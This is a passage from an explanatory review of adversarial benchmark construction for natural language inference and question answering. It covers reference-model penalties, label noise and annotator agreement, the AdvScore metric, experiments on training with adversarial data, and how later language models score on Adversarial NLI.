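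There is less evidence on human-written tests. Phang and colleagues also ran their models on the development sets of Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, after training them only on ordinary data. On R1, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored clearly above it. On R2 and R3, most scored at chance, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and the larger RoBERTa scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, models generally did worse on the sets written against stronger reference models. These results match the filtering experiments, but only two of the 18 models, the larger BERT and the larger RoBERTa, were reference models for the human writers. Phang and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about how much adversarial collection penalises the reference model.

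In 2022 Phang and colleagues presented a one-page version of the study at the workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection. It adds a third method, TextFooler, an automated attack that substitutes words in existing examples. They report that all three methods can produce harder tests, and that using a stronger reference model lowers scores more. They also warn that rankings can be unstable and advise researchers to "tread carefully". The abstract gives no figures for TextFooler, so it adds little evidence about the size of that method's penalty.

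The simplest safeguard is to leave the reference model out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the reference model to judge how difficult an adversarial test is. The RoBERTa results suggest that other models with the same pretrained base should also be left out, or at least have their scores marked. Filtering with several models might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would take more resources and still select examples that people disagree about.

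A large difference between two models is more trustworthy when neither is related to the reference model and at least one scores well above chance. For example, the larger DeBERTa models' lead over models that scored at chance on R2 and R3 is good evidence that the DeBERTa models handled those examples better. A one-point lead over another model on the same test is very weak evidence. BERT's 13-point lead over RoBERTa isn't evidence of ability, because BERT scored only at chance and the examples were written against RoBERTa.

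The effect on newer models is less certain. Phang and colleagues mostly tested BERT-like models, which encode a text and then classify it, and left out text-generating models such as GPT-3. Two large language models that aren't built on RoBERTa should avoid the most direct form of the penalty on R2 and R3. They could still share some of RoBERTa's weaknesses to different degrees, since Nie and colleagues suggest these may come partly from the pretraining text. The model whose pretraining text differed more from RoBERTa's would then gain the kind of undeserved lead Bowman and Dahl described.

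## Whether the examples are clear and easy for people

An example that every model gets wrong may have the wrong label. A low score is evidence of a weakness in the models only if careful people agree on the answers, and a test built from a model's errors is more likely to include examples on which people disagree.

### How wrong labels collect among a model's errors

Suppose writers mislabel 30 of 1,000 examples (3%). If a model disagrees with all 30 of those labels and gets 97 of the other 970 examples (10%) wrong, then 30 of its 127 apparent errors (24%) are the writers' mistakes.

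Verification removes most of them if the verifiers are good. In Adversarial NLI, two of up to three verifiers had to accept the writer's label. If each verifier accepts a label with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of survival is:

p² + 2p(1 − p)p = p²(3 − 2p)

If verifiers accept a correct label 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, about 97% of the real errors and 10% of the wrong labels pass verification. That leaves 94 real errors and 3 wrong labels, which brings the share of wrong labels back to about 3%.

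The result is worse if whatever misled the writer also misleads the verifiers. The table gives the share of apparent errors that come from wrong labels, including for a better model that truly fails only 2% of the time.

| | Model truly fails 10% | Model truly fails 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 24% | 61% |
| After, if verifiers accept 20% of wrong labels | 3% | 14% |
| After, if verifiers accept 50% of wrong labels | 14% | 44% |

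Even after verification, the test written against the better model is the dirtier one.

Something similar happened in Adversarial NLI. The model disagreed with the writer, and verifiers did not back the writer, on 11.4% of submissions in R1, 8.5% in R2 and 8.9% in R3. These figures are the differences between the error rates that Nie and colleagues reported before and after verification. Such cases became only slightly rarer after R1, while verified errors fell by more than half, so verifiers rejected a growing share of the apparent errors. Some of the rejected labels were probably correct, but contested labels were still much more common than the 3% in the example, and the figures leave out any wrong labels that the model agreed with.

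### How often the verifiers disagreed

The appendix to *Adversarial NLI* reports the percentage of verifiers' labels that matched the writer's. It also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much several people agree beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 if they always agree.

| | SNLI | MNLI | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the writer's label | 85.8% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
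| Fleiss' kappa | 0.70 | not given | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On these figures, the adversarial examples look about as clear as ordinary ones, but the comparison is biased in favor of Adversarial NLI. Its kappas cover the development and test sets, which contain only examples that passed verification. At least one of the first two verifiers must have agreed with the writer on each example, so agreement could not have fallen below 50%. The SNLI figures cover all the pairs that people checked, regardless of how they voted.

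For nearly a third of the published development and test examples, one of the first two verifiers chose a different label from the writer's. This share, s, follows from the first two verifiers' rate of agreement with the writer, which is 1 − s/2. That makes s about 28% in R1, 31% in R2 and 32% in R3. Kappa gives the same percentages, since with three equally common labels it simplifies to 1 − s for the writer and the first two verifiers.

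Nie and colleagues did not report human performance on the finished test, so their results have no counterpart to the human score of 87.1 on GLUE. The verifiers' agreement is a poor substitute, because the same votes decided which examples to keep. New workers would probably match the official labels less than 84% to 86% of the time, since some examples were kept only because verifiers happened to agree with the label by chance. More careful readers, or a majority vote among several workers, might do better.

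To set a sound human baseline, new people would label the test after some practice, without seeing the official answers, and their individual and majority scores would be reported separately. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a model that scores 85% is as good as people, better, or much worse than a careful reader. The lack of a baseline matters much less for the early results, because RoBERTa scored below 50% on R2 and R3, which is lower than any plausible human score.

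### What the experts flagged

The expert who labelled types of inference for Nie and colleagues also flagged 4% of the examples in R1 and 3% in R2 and R3 as ambiguous or debatable. The linguist who did the larger study for Williams and colleagues had separate tags for imperfections, and used the error tag to mark disagreement with the official label in 3.3% of examples in R1, 2.5% in R2 and 2.2% in R3. Ambiguous examples, for which more than one label seemed right, were similarly rare. Spelling mistakes were the most common imperfection, found in about 5% to 6% of examples.

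One of the errors concerns Albert Levitt, an American judge. In the passage, he died on 18 June 1968, but in the hypothesis his life "ended in the summer of 1978". The official label is neutral, but the reference model chose contradiction, which looks right. A model that reads the dates correctly therefore loses a point on this example.

In one ambiguous example, the passage describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film, and the hypothesis is that it is seven years old this year. The answer depends on the current year and the month of the first broadcast. Another tag, debatable reasoning, covers inferences that rest on opinion. One passage calls *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* a comic science fiction film. The model inferred that the film is humorous, but the official label is neutral. Debatable examples were three times as common in R3 as in R1, which Williams and colleagues attribute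 partly to the new genres.

These low rates are less reliable than they look. In a 2020 preprint of the study, Williams and colleagues had a second expert independently tag 200 of the examples. The two experts agreed on whether to use the error tag in 94.5% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, the version for two people, was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. These figures imply that the experts flagged 11 examples as errors between them but never the same one, so they agreed only on examples that neither flagged. For ambiguity, kappa was 0.19, which implies that they flagged 16 examples between them but both flagged only two of them.

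So each expert missed problems that the other saw, or they disagreed about what counts as a problem. Counting every flag from either expert gives at most 27 examples with a doubtful label, or 13.5% of the sample. That would be enough to make a comparison between two strong models unreliable, but it can't explain why models failed on half the test. The real rate could be higher, because the experts knew the official label when they worked out how a person would reach it, which may have made them more inclined to accept it.

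Models also did not do especially badly on the imperfect examples. ALBERT, the best model in the published study, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.59 on them, compared with 0.56 to 0.64 for the five broad types of inference. This is weak evidence about the labels, however, because many of the imperfections were spelling mistakes.

### Disagreement with and without a mistake

When two verifiers agree with a label and one rejects it, you can't tell from the votes alone who was mistaken. The verifier who chose neutral for the melee weapons example from R2 had a reasonable case.

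An R1 example had the same pattern of votes. The passage describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth as a politician and the elder brother of a novelist. The hypothesis is that he has a brother who was a novelist and a politician. The official label is neutral because the passage doesn't mention whether the novelist was also in politics. One verifier chose entailment, as the model had, and probably attached "politician" to the wrong brother. This looks like a slip rather than a real difference in interpretation, which is how the vote on melee weapons looks.

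Three votes are also too few to estimate what share of people in general would accept a label. Under the survival formula above, an example passes the check 65% of the time if 60% of people would accept its label, and 35% of the time if only 40% would. The check therefore admits a fair number of examples whose official label most people would reject, if writers submit enough of them.

In 2020 Nie, Zhou and Bansal released ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each pair. With that many votes, a 60% majority has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it can be distinguished from a 40% minority. A near-even split is strong evidence that people disagree about the pair, and three dissenting votes out of 100 may just be mistakes. But the pairs come from SNLI, MNLI and a separate test of explanatory reasoning, so ChaosNLI doesn't correct any labels in Adversarial NLI.

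Even 100 votes can't establish whether a minority has good reasons for its label. VariErr NLI (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) collects those reasons. Annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs and explained each label, then in a second round judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it no longer stands by it. If the explanation holds up, the disagreement is legitimate, even when other people chose a different label for equally good reasons.

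VariErr NLI doesn't relabel Adversarial NLI either, but its method would suit that dataset well, because the writers who fooled the model had to explain their labels. New annotators could first judge those explanations, then add reasons for any other label they preferred.

### Whether adversarial collection favours ambiguous examples

Phang and colleagues found that automatic filtering keeps examples on which annotators disagree. Li and Michael (2022) explain in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* how human writers could produce the same effect. Writers look for examples on which they disagree with the model, and these are easiest to find where people also disagree with each other. The verifiers might then overcorrect by throwing out too many ambiguous examples.

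The first of these effects follows from how researchers measure error during training. The loss on an example is the average of −ln q over people, where q is the probability the model gave to the label each person chose. Suppose people split evenly between entailment and neutral on sentence pair A, and the model gives each label 50%. The model matches people's judgements perfectly, but its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. On pair B, everyone chooses contradiction and the model gives it 80%, so the loss is 0.22. A search for the highest loss picks pair A, even though the model has nothing to learn from it.

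The remedy is to subtract the entropy of people's answers, which measures how much they disagree. The entropy is 0.69 for pair A and zero for pair B, so subtracting it leaves zero for A and 0.22 for B, and pair B now ranks first. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. Li and Michael regard the verification step in Adversarial NLI as a practical approximation of this subtraction. The approximation is crude because the step can also remove an ambiguous example on which the model is confidently wrong.

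They looked for signs of such a bias in models trained on the data. They fine-tuned three versions of RoBERTa, one on SNLI and MNLI, one on Adversarial NLI alone, and one on all three datasets, and tested each on the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the versions at any level of ambiguity. But the version trained only on Adversarial NLI was much more confident. Its probabilities were further from the distribution of people's labels, and the gap grew faster as people disagreed more. When it was more than 80% confident on SNLI pairs, it was right less often than the other versions were at similar confidence. This difference was borderline on MNLI. Training on all three datasets removed the problem.

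Li and Michael suspect that verification left too few ambiguous examples, or that writers preferred safe tricks to arguable ones. They also consider whether the model was unfamiliar with SNLI and MNLI. Verification is unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the training examples never went through it. The model's label matched the writer's on those examples, which may be more likely when an example is clear.

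The experiment is therefore a useful warning against training on adversarial data alone, which Nie and colleagues did not do for their main models. It is only indirect evidence about the test sets. The verifiers' split votes on nearly a third of examples are more informative about them.

### Putting people and models on one scale

A good adversarial example should be clear to people and difficult for models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* combines these two requirements in a measure called AdvScore. AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the skill of each person and model and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

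The probability that a test-taker with skill β answers a question correctly is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

A question's difficulty, θ, is the skill level at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, γ, is how sharply that chance rises with skill. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, so skilled people may do no better than others. Its γ would then be close to zero, which puts everyone's chance near 50%. A well-written hard question could have the same overall success rate but a high γ, because the people who got it right would mostly be the skilled ones.

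The main part of AdvScore is the margin, μ. To calculate it, the team takes the people with above-average skill among the people and the models with above-average skill among the models, and averages the skill in each group. The margin is the first group's chance of a correct answer minus the second's:

μ = p(skilled people) − p(skilled models)

The next step is a discount for disagreement among experts, defined as people whose skill is at least one standard deviation above the average. The discount, δ, is the average distance between each expert's estimated chance of success and the experts' mean. If two experts have chances of 80% and 90%, δ is 0.05.

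Finally, a question gets a bonus, κ, for separating skilled test-takers from unskilled ones. The team calculates the information that the question provides at each level of skill, γ²p(1 − p), and adds it up over all levels. For a positive γ the total is simply γ, so the bonus is κ = 1 − e^(−γ), which runs from zero towards one. The full score is:

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

A data set's AdvScore is the average over its questions. The team calculated it for four data sets, using answers from people and ten models. AdvQA is their own set of 182 trivia questions, and TrickMe contains the Quizbowl questions from Wallace and colleagues. In FM2, people wrote true or false claims to go with evidence from Wikipedia. Bamboogle's questions require two steps, such as finding the second largest US state and then its capital.

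| | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | Discrimination κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

For AdvQA, skilled people's chance of a correct answer was 17 percentage points higher than skilled models'. The discount divides this margin of 0.17 by 1.08, giving 0.157, and the bonus multiplies the result by 1.93, giving 0.30. The reported score is slightly higher, at 0.31, because the published components are rounded and the team averaged the scores of individual questions. Bamboogle separates skilled from unskilled test-takers just as well, but its margin is negative, so the bonus pushes its score further below zero.

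The discount is less effective at catching ambiguity than its purpose suggests. On the Georgia question, every expert's estimated chance would be near 50%, so δ would be close to zero. The score would still be low, but only because the margin would also be close to zero. A clear question can get a larger discount if its difficulty falls between the skill levels of two experts, since one will probably get it right and the other wrong. The low δ values in the table are therefore weak evidence that the questions are unambiguous.

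AdvQA's high score is partly due to careful selection. The team found that crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, such as who led the "final siege" of Constantinople, so they turned to trivia experts. An editor revised and filtered 399 submissions, and the team dropped more questions after players in live tournaments objected to them. This is much more screening than two or three verifiers can provide, though the team may also have dropped some questions because players found them hard.

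The data sets also differ in who answered the questions. Trivia teams and crowdworkers answered AdvQA, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one Bamboogle crowdworker replied "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. The question is clear. The negative score partly reflects what these crowdworkers knew, and a Quizbowl team might have made it positive.

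The team also traced the scores from 2020 to 2024 by adding the models released each year. TrickMe began with the highest score and fell sharply over the next four years. Bamboogle and FM2 have been negative since 2022. AdvQA declined least and had the highest score in 2024, but its questions were written in 2023, so its earlier scores come from running older models on newer questions. The 2020 scores are uncertain for every data set because the only model for that year was a passage-retrieval system. The decline is still plausible, since the later models include GPT-4 and Llama 3.

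The team did not score Adversarial NLI. The most similar dataset it scored is FM2, which also pairs a short written claim with a passage of evidence. FM2's score of −0.07 suggests that claims written to fool someone can become as easy for models as for people, but it is close to no difference. FM2's low discrimination may also come partly from its true-or-false format. Anyone can get half of the questions right by guessing, and the formula makes no allowance for this, so the resulting flat pattern of answers makes the questions appear to separate people poorly. Guessing would affect Adversarial NLI less because it has three labels, but scoring it would first require answers from enough people to estimate their skill.

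## Whether repeated rounds of collection produce models that do better elsewhere

Dynabench's designers expected repeated rounds to produce better models as well as harder tests. Training a model on the failures that writers collect also tests whether those failures are general. They exposed something useful about language if the model improves on tests written without any model, but were probably narrow if it improves only on other adversarial sets. Adversarial NLI did not settle this, because its training data helped mostly on rounds the model had already trained on and made little difference on most older tests.

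A model trained on questions that fooled BERT could also do poorly elsewhere because those questions leave out much of what BERT could already do. A new model still has to learn those skills.

### One round of questions, with and without a model

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a randomised experiment. Crowdworkers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions whose answers were phrases in the passage. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, and a control group worked without a model. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and earned a base pay of $0.75 for five questions. The adversarial groups also earned $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay. Over seven months, 741 people wrote about 150,000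 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

The team then built three training sets of equal size. For each passage, one set took only the questions that had fooled BERT. Another took the same number at random from all five attempts to fool it, and the ordinary set took that number at random from the control group's five questions. Each of these sets had about 11,300 training questions, and each of the sets based on ELECTRA had about 14,600.

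Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. They tested the resulting models on the three adversarial sets from *Beat the AI* and on twelve other question answering data sets from a 2019 competition. The table shows the models' average exact-match scores (the percentage of answers identical to the official one) for the sets based on BERT.

| Model and tests | Ordinary questions | Sample of all attempts | Successful attempts only |
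|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 3 adversarial sets | 17.7 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| BERT, 12 outside sets | 33.2 | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa, 3 adversarial sets | 24.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| RoBERTa, 12 outside sets | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| ELECTRA, 3 adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA, 12 outside sets | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.5 |

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial data usually improves a model's performance on other adversarial sets but worsens it on outside ones. BERT models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better than those trained on adversarial questions on nine of the twelve outside sets, by more than ten points on six of them.

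On average, only RoBERTa gained much on the adversarial sets, and BERT did slightly worse on them after training on successful attempts alone. BERT's scores also varied a lot between runs, so RoBERTa's are more reliable. Scores on outside sets fell a lot after training on successful attempts, but only a little after training on the sample of all attempts. With that sample, RoBERTa lost 1.3 points on the outside sets and gained 9.2 on the adversarial sets. One of the outside sets, DROP, was also adversarially collected, and RoBERTa did much better on it after adversarial training. Without DROP, RoBERTa's loss from the sample of all attempts doubles to 2.6 points.

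The team infers that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Wrong official answers may be part of the reason, because a model that disagrees with one is counted as fooled. If 5% of the roughly 50,000 questions written against BERT had a wrong official answer and BERT disagreed with every one, those questions would make up 18% of the 13,600 that fooled it. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the team discarded a writer's work if at least 20% of the checked ones were wrong, so many errors could have remained. In Adversarial NLI, where two or three people checked every successful attempt, Nie and colleagues found that a model learned more from successful attempts than from unsuccessful ones.

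The results for the sample of all attempts changed when Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each set together with 23,100 questions from Natural Questions, a Google data set. With this sample, the model averaged 37.0 on the adversarial sets and 47.0 on the outside ones, compared with 28.7 and 47.7 with the control group's questions. The adversarial questions therefore greatly improved scores on similar tests but made little difference elsewhere. Using only the successful attempts still lowered the average on the outside sets by 5.5 points.

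The kinds of questions people wrote help explain the losses. In the development sets of 1,130 questions each, "when" began 148 of the control group's questions but only 50 of those that fooled BERT. "Who" began 220 and 159 respectively, and "what" began 416 and 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about them less often. This is Bowman and Dahl's coverage objection applied to training data. Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions instead of writing new ones, as DynaSent's writers edited existing reviews.

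### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik's experiment had only one round, so its writers never faced a model that had been trained on their attacks. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the benefits of adversarial collection would appear only after many rounds.

To make many rounds affordable, the team used only ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever, weather signs and Michael Faraday's childhood. Workers wrote statements that a paragraph either did or did not entail. The team merged the neutral and contradiction labels into one because people often disagree about which of the two applies.

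Three groups each wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model. Another wrote against the same RoBERTa throughout, already fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. The third started with that RoBERTa, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the group had written. Other workers labelled each statement, and the researchers kept it only if all three labellers agreed or, failing that, four out of five did. This left about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per group.

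In the last round, a writer working without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the paragraph states almost directly. A writer trying to fool the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." This follows from the paragraph, which says his father was the third of ten children, but the model got it wrong.

For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without using a model. The team removed 21 statements because too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. New crowdworkers labeled 93.2% of the rest correctly.

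Ordinary data produced the most accurate model for the first four rounds, but its advantage disappeared as accuracy levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on statements written against the updated RoBERTa was ahead, at up to 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary-data model was about 79% accurate. The model trained on fixed-model data came in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. Writing against a fixed model therefore helped by the end, and updating the model helped further.

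Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to the variety and difficulty of the statements. The ones written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for ordinary ones, and used more varied vocabulary. Their grammar became more complex from round to round, which did not happen in the other two groups. They also contained fewer artefacts, since a hypothesis-only model got 69.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary ones. The team suggests a model struggles to learn from a few varied, difficult examples but benefits from many. This is plausible, though comparing the finished data sets can't show which of these differences caused the gain.

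The advantage of updated-model data was smaller for ALBERT, a model the writers had not tried to fool. Trained on all 20 rounds, ALBERT scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with fixed-model data and 85.8% with updated-model data. The 2.7-point gain from ordinary to updated-model data is about half of RoBERTa's, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Some of RoBERTa's gain was therefore probably specific to that model.

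Statements written against the updated model each cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value, because more ordinary statements would have added little once accuracy had levelled off.

The gains did not extend to other texts. On MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, all three models did about as well as the RoBERTa they started from.

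### Why the two experiments differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. In Wallace's experiment too, models trained on ordinary data were ahead after a few rounds, and neither experiment showed a general improvement on tests with new texts.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much writers produced for each passage. Kaushik's main training sets had 11,330 questions about 3,412 passages, or 3.3 per passage, while Wallace's had about 700 statements per paragraph. After hundreds of statements about Faraday's childhood, writers have little reason to look for anything new unless they are trying to fool a retrained model. Kaushik's writers were far from running out of questions, so an incentive to avoid easy ones mainly distorted the mix of questions.

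The models also differed in their previous training. Kaushik's main comparison used models with no previous training in question answering, so they had to learn the easy cases from the same questions as the hard ones. Wallace's RoBERTa had already learned ordinary NLI from hundreds of thousands of pairs, so its further training could focus on harder ones.

Finally, the tests measured different things. Wallace's experts tried to write challenging statements about the training paragraphs, drawing loosely on the inference types that Williams and colleagues had identified in Adversarial NLI. Their test does not depend on any model's errors, but it may favour models trained on difficult statements more than a sample of everyday language would.

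The lack of improvement on MNLI and HANS is weak evidence against the method at a larger scale, since a model could hardly learn much about language in general from ten paragraphs. A stronger test would run many rounds over thousands of passages, but this would be expensive, since matching Wallace's number of statements per passage on Kaushik's 3,412 passages would take about 2.4 million statements.

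### A theory of when progress stops

In the idealised process that Shirali and colleagues analysed, the error rate of a three-model majority vote falls to the order of ε², where ε is the highest error rate a model may have on its own training mixture. This result requires that the original data be representative and that the family of models the researchers are using include a perfect one. The guarantee follows from giving equal weight in each mixture to the original data and to each earlier model's errors.

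Suppose a task consists of 10,000 equally common examples and ε is 5%. Model 1 misses at most 500 of them. These make up half of model 2's training mixture, so model 2 can miss at most 10% of them, or 50, without exceeding an error rate of 5% overall. Model 3's mixture has three equal parts, so it can miss at most 15% of any part. That is 75 of model 1's errors and 150 of model 2's, since model 2 may have missed up to 1,000 examples in total. The vote fails only if at least two models are wrong, which can happen on at most 50 + 75 + 150 = 275 examples, or 2.75%. In general, the bound is:

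2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

Three rounds therefore bring a large improvement if ε is small. When ε is 1%, the bound is about 0.11%. If ε exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%, the bound is higher than the first model's error rate and does not guarantee any improvement. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, still misclassified 9% of MNLI and between 26% and 56% of each adversarial test, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee there. Nie and colleagues also judged each new model alone instead of combining the models by vote.

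Progress can stall after three rounds because the errors that all models share may never make up enough of the data to force a correction. Suppose each model misses 400 of the same 10,000 examples, including 20 that every model misses and 380 that no earlier model missed. Each model's error rate is 4% on the original data and 5% (20 out of 400) on any earlier model's errors. Every model therefore stays within the 5% limit, but the vote always gets those 20 examples wrong. This could continue for 26 rounds before too few new examples were left to miss. Shirali and colleagues prove that cases of this kind exist for any number of rounds.

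In their SNLI simulations, where a program replaced the writers, runs whose early errors followed this pattern tended to end with higher error rates. The pattern at round 6 correlated with the final error rate at 0.68, while the error rate at round 6 barely predicted the final one. What the theory describes therefore seems to happen outside contrived cases, though the simulation can't show how human writers would respond.

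Label noise makes things worse because it breaks the assumption that a perfect model exists. Suppose a two-label task has 10,000 examples, 600 of them randomly labeled. Any model will get about 300 of those 600 wrong. If it misses only 1% of the other 9,400, the noisy examples make up 300 of its 394 apparent errors, or 76%. If these errors are then mixed equally with the original data, about 41% of the weight goes to examples with random labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that such examples keep a substantial part of the weight for on the order of δ/ε rounds, where δ is their share of the task and exceeds ε.

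As an alternative, Shirali and colleagues propose a hierarchical design. The organisers run three rounds and combine the three resulting models by vote. Writers then look for the combined model's errors, which go into the starting data for another three rounds. The organisers repeat this until they have three combined models, then combine those by vote. The error rate falls to the order of ε³, and Shirali and colleagues show that this design can't guarantee anything better.

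This takes nine rounds of training, and the final system has to run nine models. The three blocks have to run in sequence, because separate groups of writers might find the same weaknesses. Another level would take 27 rounds. The longest experiment Shirali and colleagues knew of, by Wallace and colleagues, had 20.

Wallace's gains after the fourth round do not contradict the theory. Each new round added training examples, which probably lowered ε. The theory assumes a fixed ε and does not account for sample size, so it doesn't cover such gains.

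### Imitating human attacks

More rounds of human writing are expensive, so in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) generated more training examples from a single round. They trained T5, Google's text-generating language model, to imitate the attacks in R1 of Adversarial NLI. They then used the imitations to train BERT and tested it on R2 and R3, which they had left out of its training.

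Their direct method trained T5 to write a hypothesis from a passage and a label. A steered method added a small classifier that adjusted T5 at each word to keep the text consistent with the label. It often recombined existing attacks. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with another about a resort at Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

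The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after Sinha and colleagues trained it first on SNLI and MNLI, then on the data in the left column. The last row uses TextFooler's word substitutions instead of imitations.

| Further training data | R1 | R2 | R3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 82 | 77 |
| R1 and direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 74 | 69 |
| R1 and steered imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 75 | 66 |
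| R1 and TextFooler's changes | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 13 | 7 |

With real R1 attacks alone, BERT did no better than guessing on the later rounds. Adding imitations raised its scores by 7 to 11 points. The direct imitations of R1 helped slightly more on R3 than real R2 data, which brought BERT to 38.4%. When Sinha and colleagues trained the generator on only 1,024 R1 examples, BERT still reached about 36% on both later rounds.

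This is evidence that attacks from one round share something with attacks from the next, even though R2 and R3 were written against RoBERTa. Some of the gain could come from shared cues in the writers' phrasing, since the hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 42.8% on R3. The team also checked 100 imitations from each method and judged the labels correct for 78% of the steered ones but only 39% of the direct ones, which still helped.

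Guessing would score about 33% on SNLI and MNLI, so scores of 13% and 7% suggest that training with TextFooler made BERT give wrong labels systematically. The comparison with TextFooler is therefore weak evidence that automated attacks in general are useless for training.

For hate speech, the evidence of improvement on later rounds is weak. Sinha and colleagues measured the probability that a model ranks a hateful entry above a harmless one. With steered imitations of the second round's attacks, this probability rose from 0.78 to 0.80 on the third round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the fourth. These gains are about as large as the standard errors.

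The later attacks were also a fixed set, and nobody tried to fool the improved BERT. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that people might adapt to it. Its gains therefore show only that it better resists existing attacks of a similar kind.

BERT also lost accuracy on ordinary pairs. After training on steered imitations, it scored 75% on SNLI and 66% on MNLI, down from 90% and 86% before any adversarial training. Training on the data sets one after another probably made the drop larger, because the later stages included no ordinary pairs. Nie and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary pairs and R1 together and saw almost no drop on MNLI.

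## How quickly later models caught up on Adversarial NLI

Training on imitated attacks brought BERT to about 40% on R3. General-purpose language models later did much better, but progress was slower than on GLUE and SuperGLUE. The best system passed GLUE's human estimate the year after the benchmark's release, and DeBERTa passed SuperGLUE's in about twenty months. Five years after Adversarial NLI appeared, a model with 405 billion parameters got at most 70% of R3 right.

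### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Nie and colleagues collected the examples in progressively harder rounds, so researchers usually report each round separately. Even scores for the same round can be hard to compare, because a fine-tuned model may have trained on more than 160,000 adversarial pairs, while a few-shot prompt contains at most a few dozen and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

The table lists these conditions separately. The fine-tuned R3 scores come from the original paper and its leaderboard. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on R3's development set. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The last two rows, from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, are averages over all three rounds.

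| Year of result | Model | Preparation | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Fine-tuned on ordinary pairs only | R3 test | 28.8% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned, including R1 to R3 | R3 test | 44.4% |
| 2019 | XLNet | Fine-tuned, including R1 to R3 | R3 test | 48.3% |
| 2021 | ALBERT | Fine-tuned, including R1 to R3 | R3 test | 53.4% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Few-shot | R3 development | 70% at most |
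| 2026 | Phi-4 | Zero-shot | R3 | 61.5 (macro-F1) |
| 2026 | Phi-4 | Few-shot, 6 examples | R3 | 63.9 (macro-F1) |
| 2026 | Qwen 3 30B | Zero-shot | R3 | 60.5 (macro-F1) |
| 2026 | Qwen 3 30B | Few-shot | R3 | 64.1 (macro-F1) |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | Zero-shot | R3 | 60.0 (macro-F1) |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | Few-shot, 24 examples | R3 | 66.8 (macro-F1) |
| 2026 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned, including R1 to R3 | R1 to R3, averaged | 56.1% |
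| 2026 | A reasoning model | Reasoned before answering | 400 examples from R1 to R3, averaged | 77.9% |

Macro-F1 differs from accuracy because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, which penalises a model that neglects one of them. If a test has 100 examples of each label, a model that gets every entailment and contradiction right but splits the neutral examples evenly between those two labels has an accuracy of 66.7% and a macro-F1 of 53.3. For a model that makes errors evenly across the labels, the two figures are about the same.

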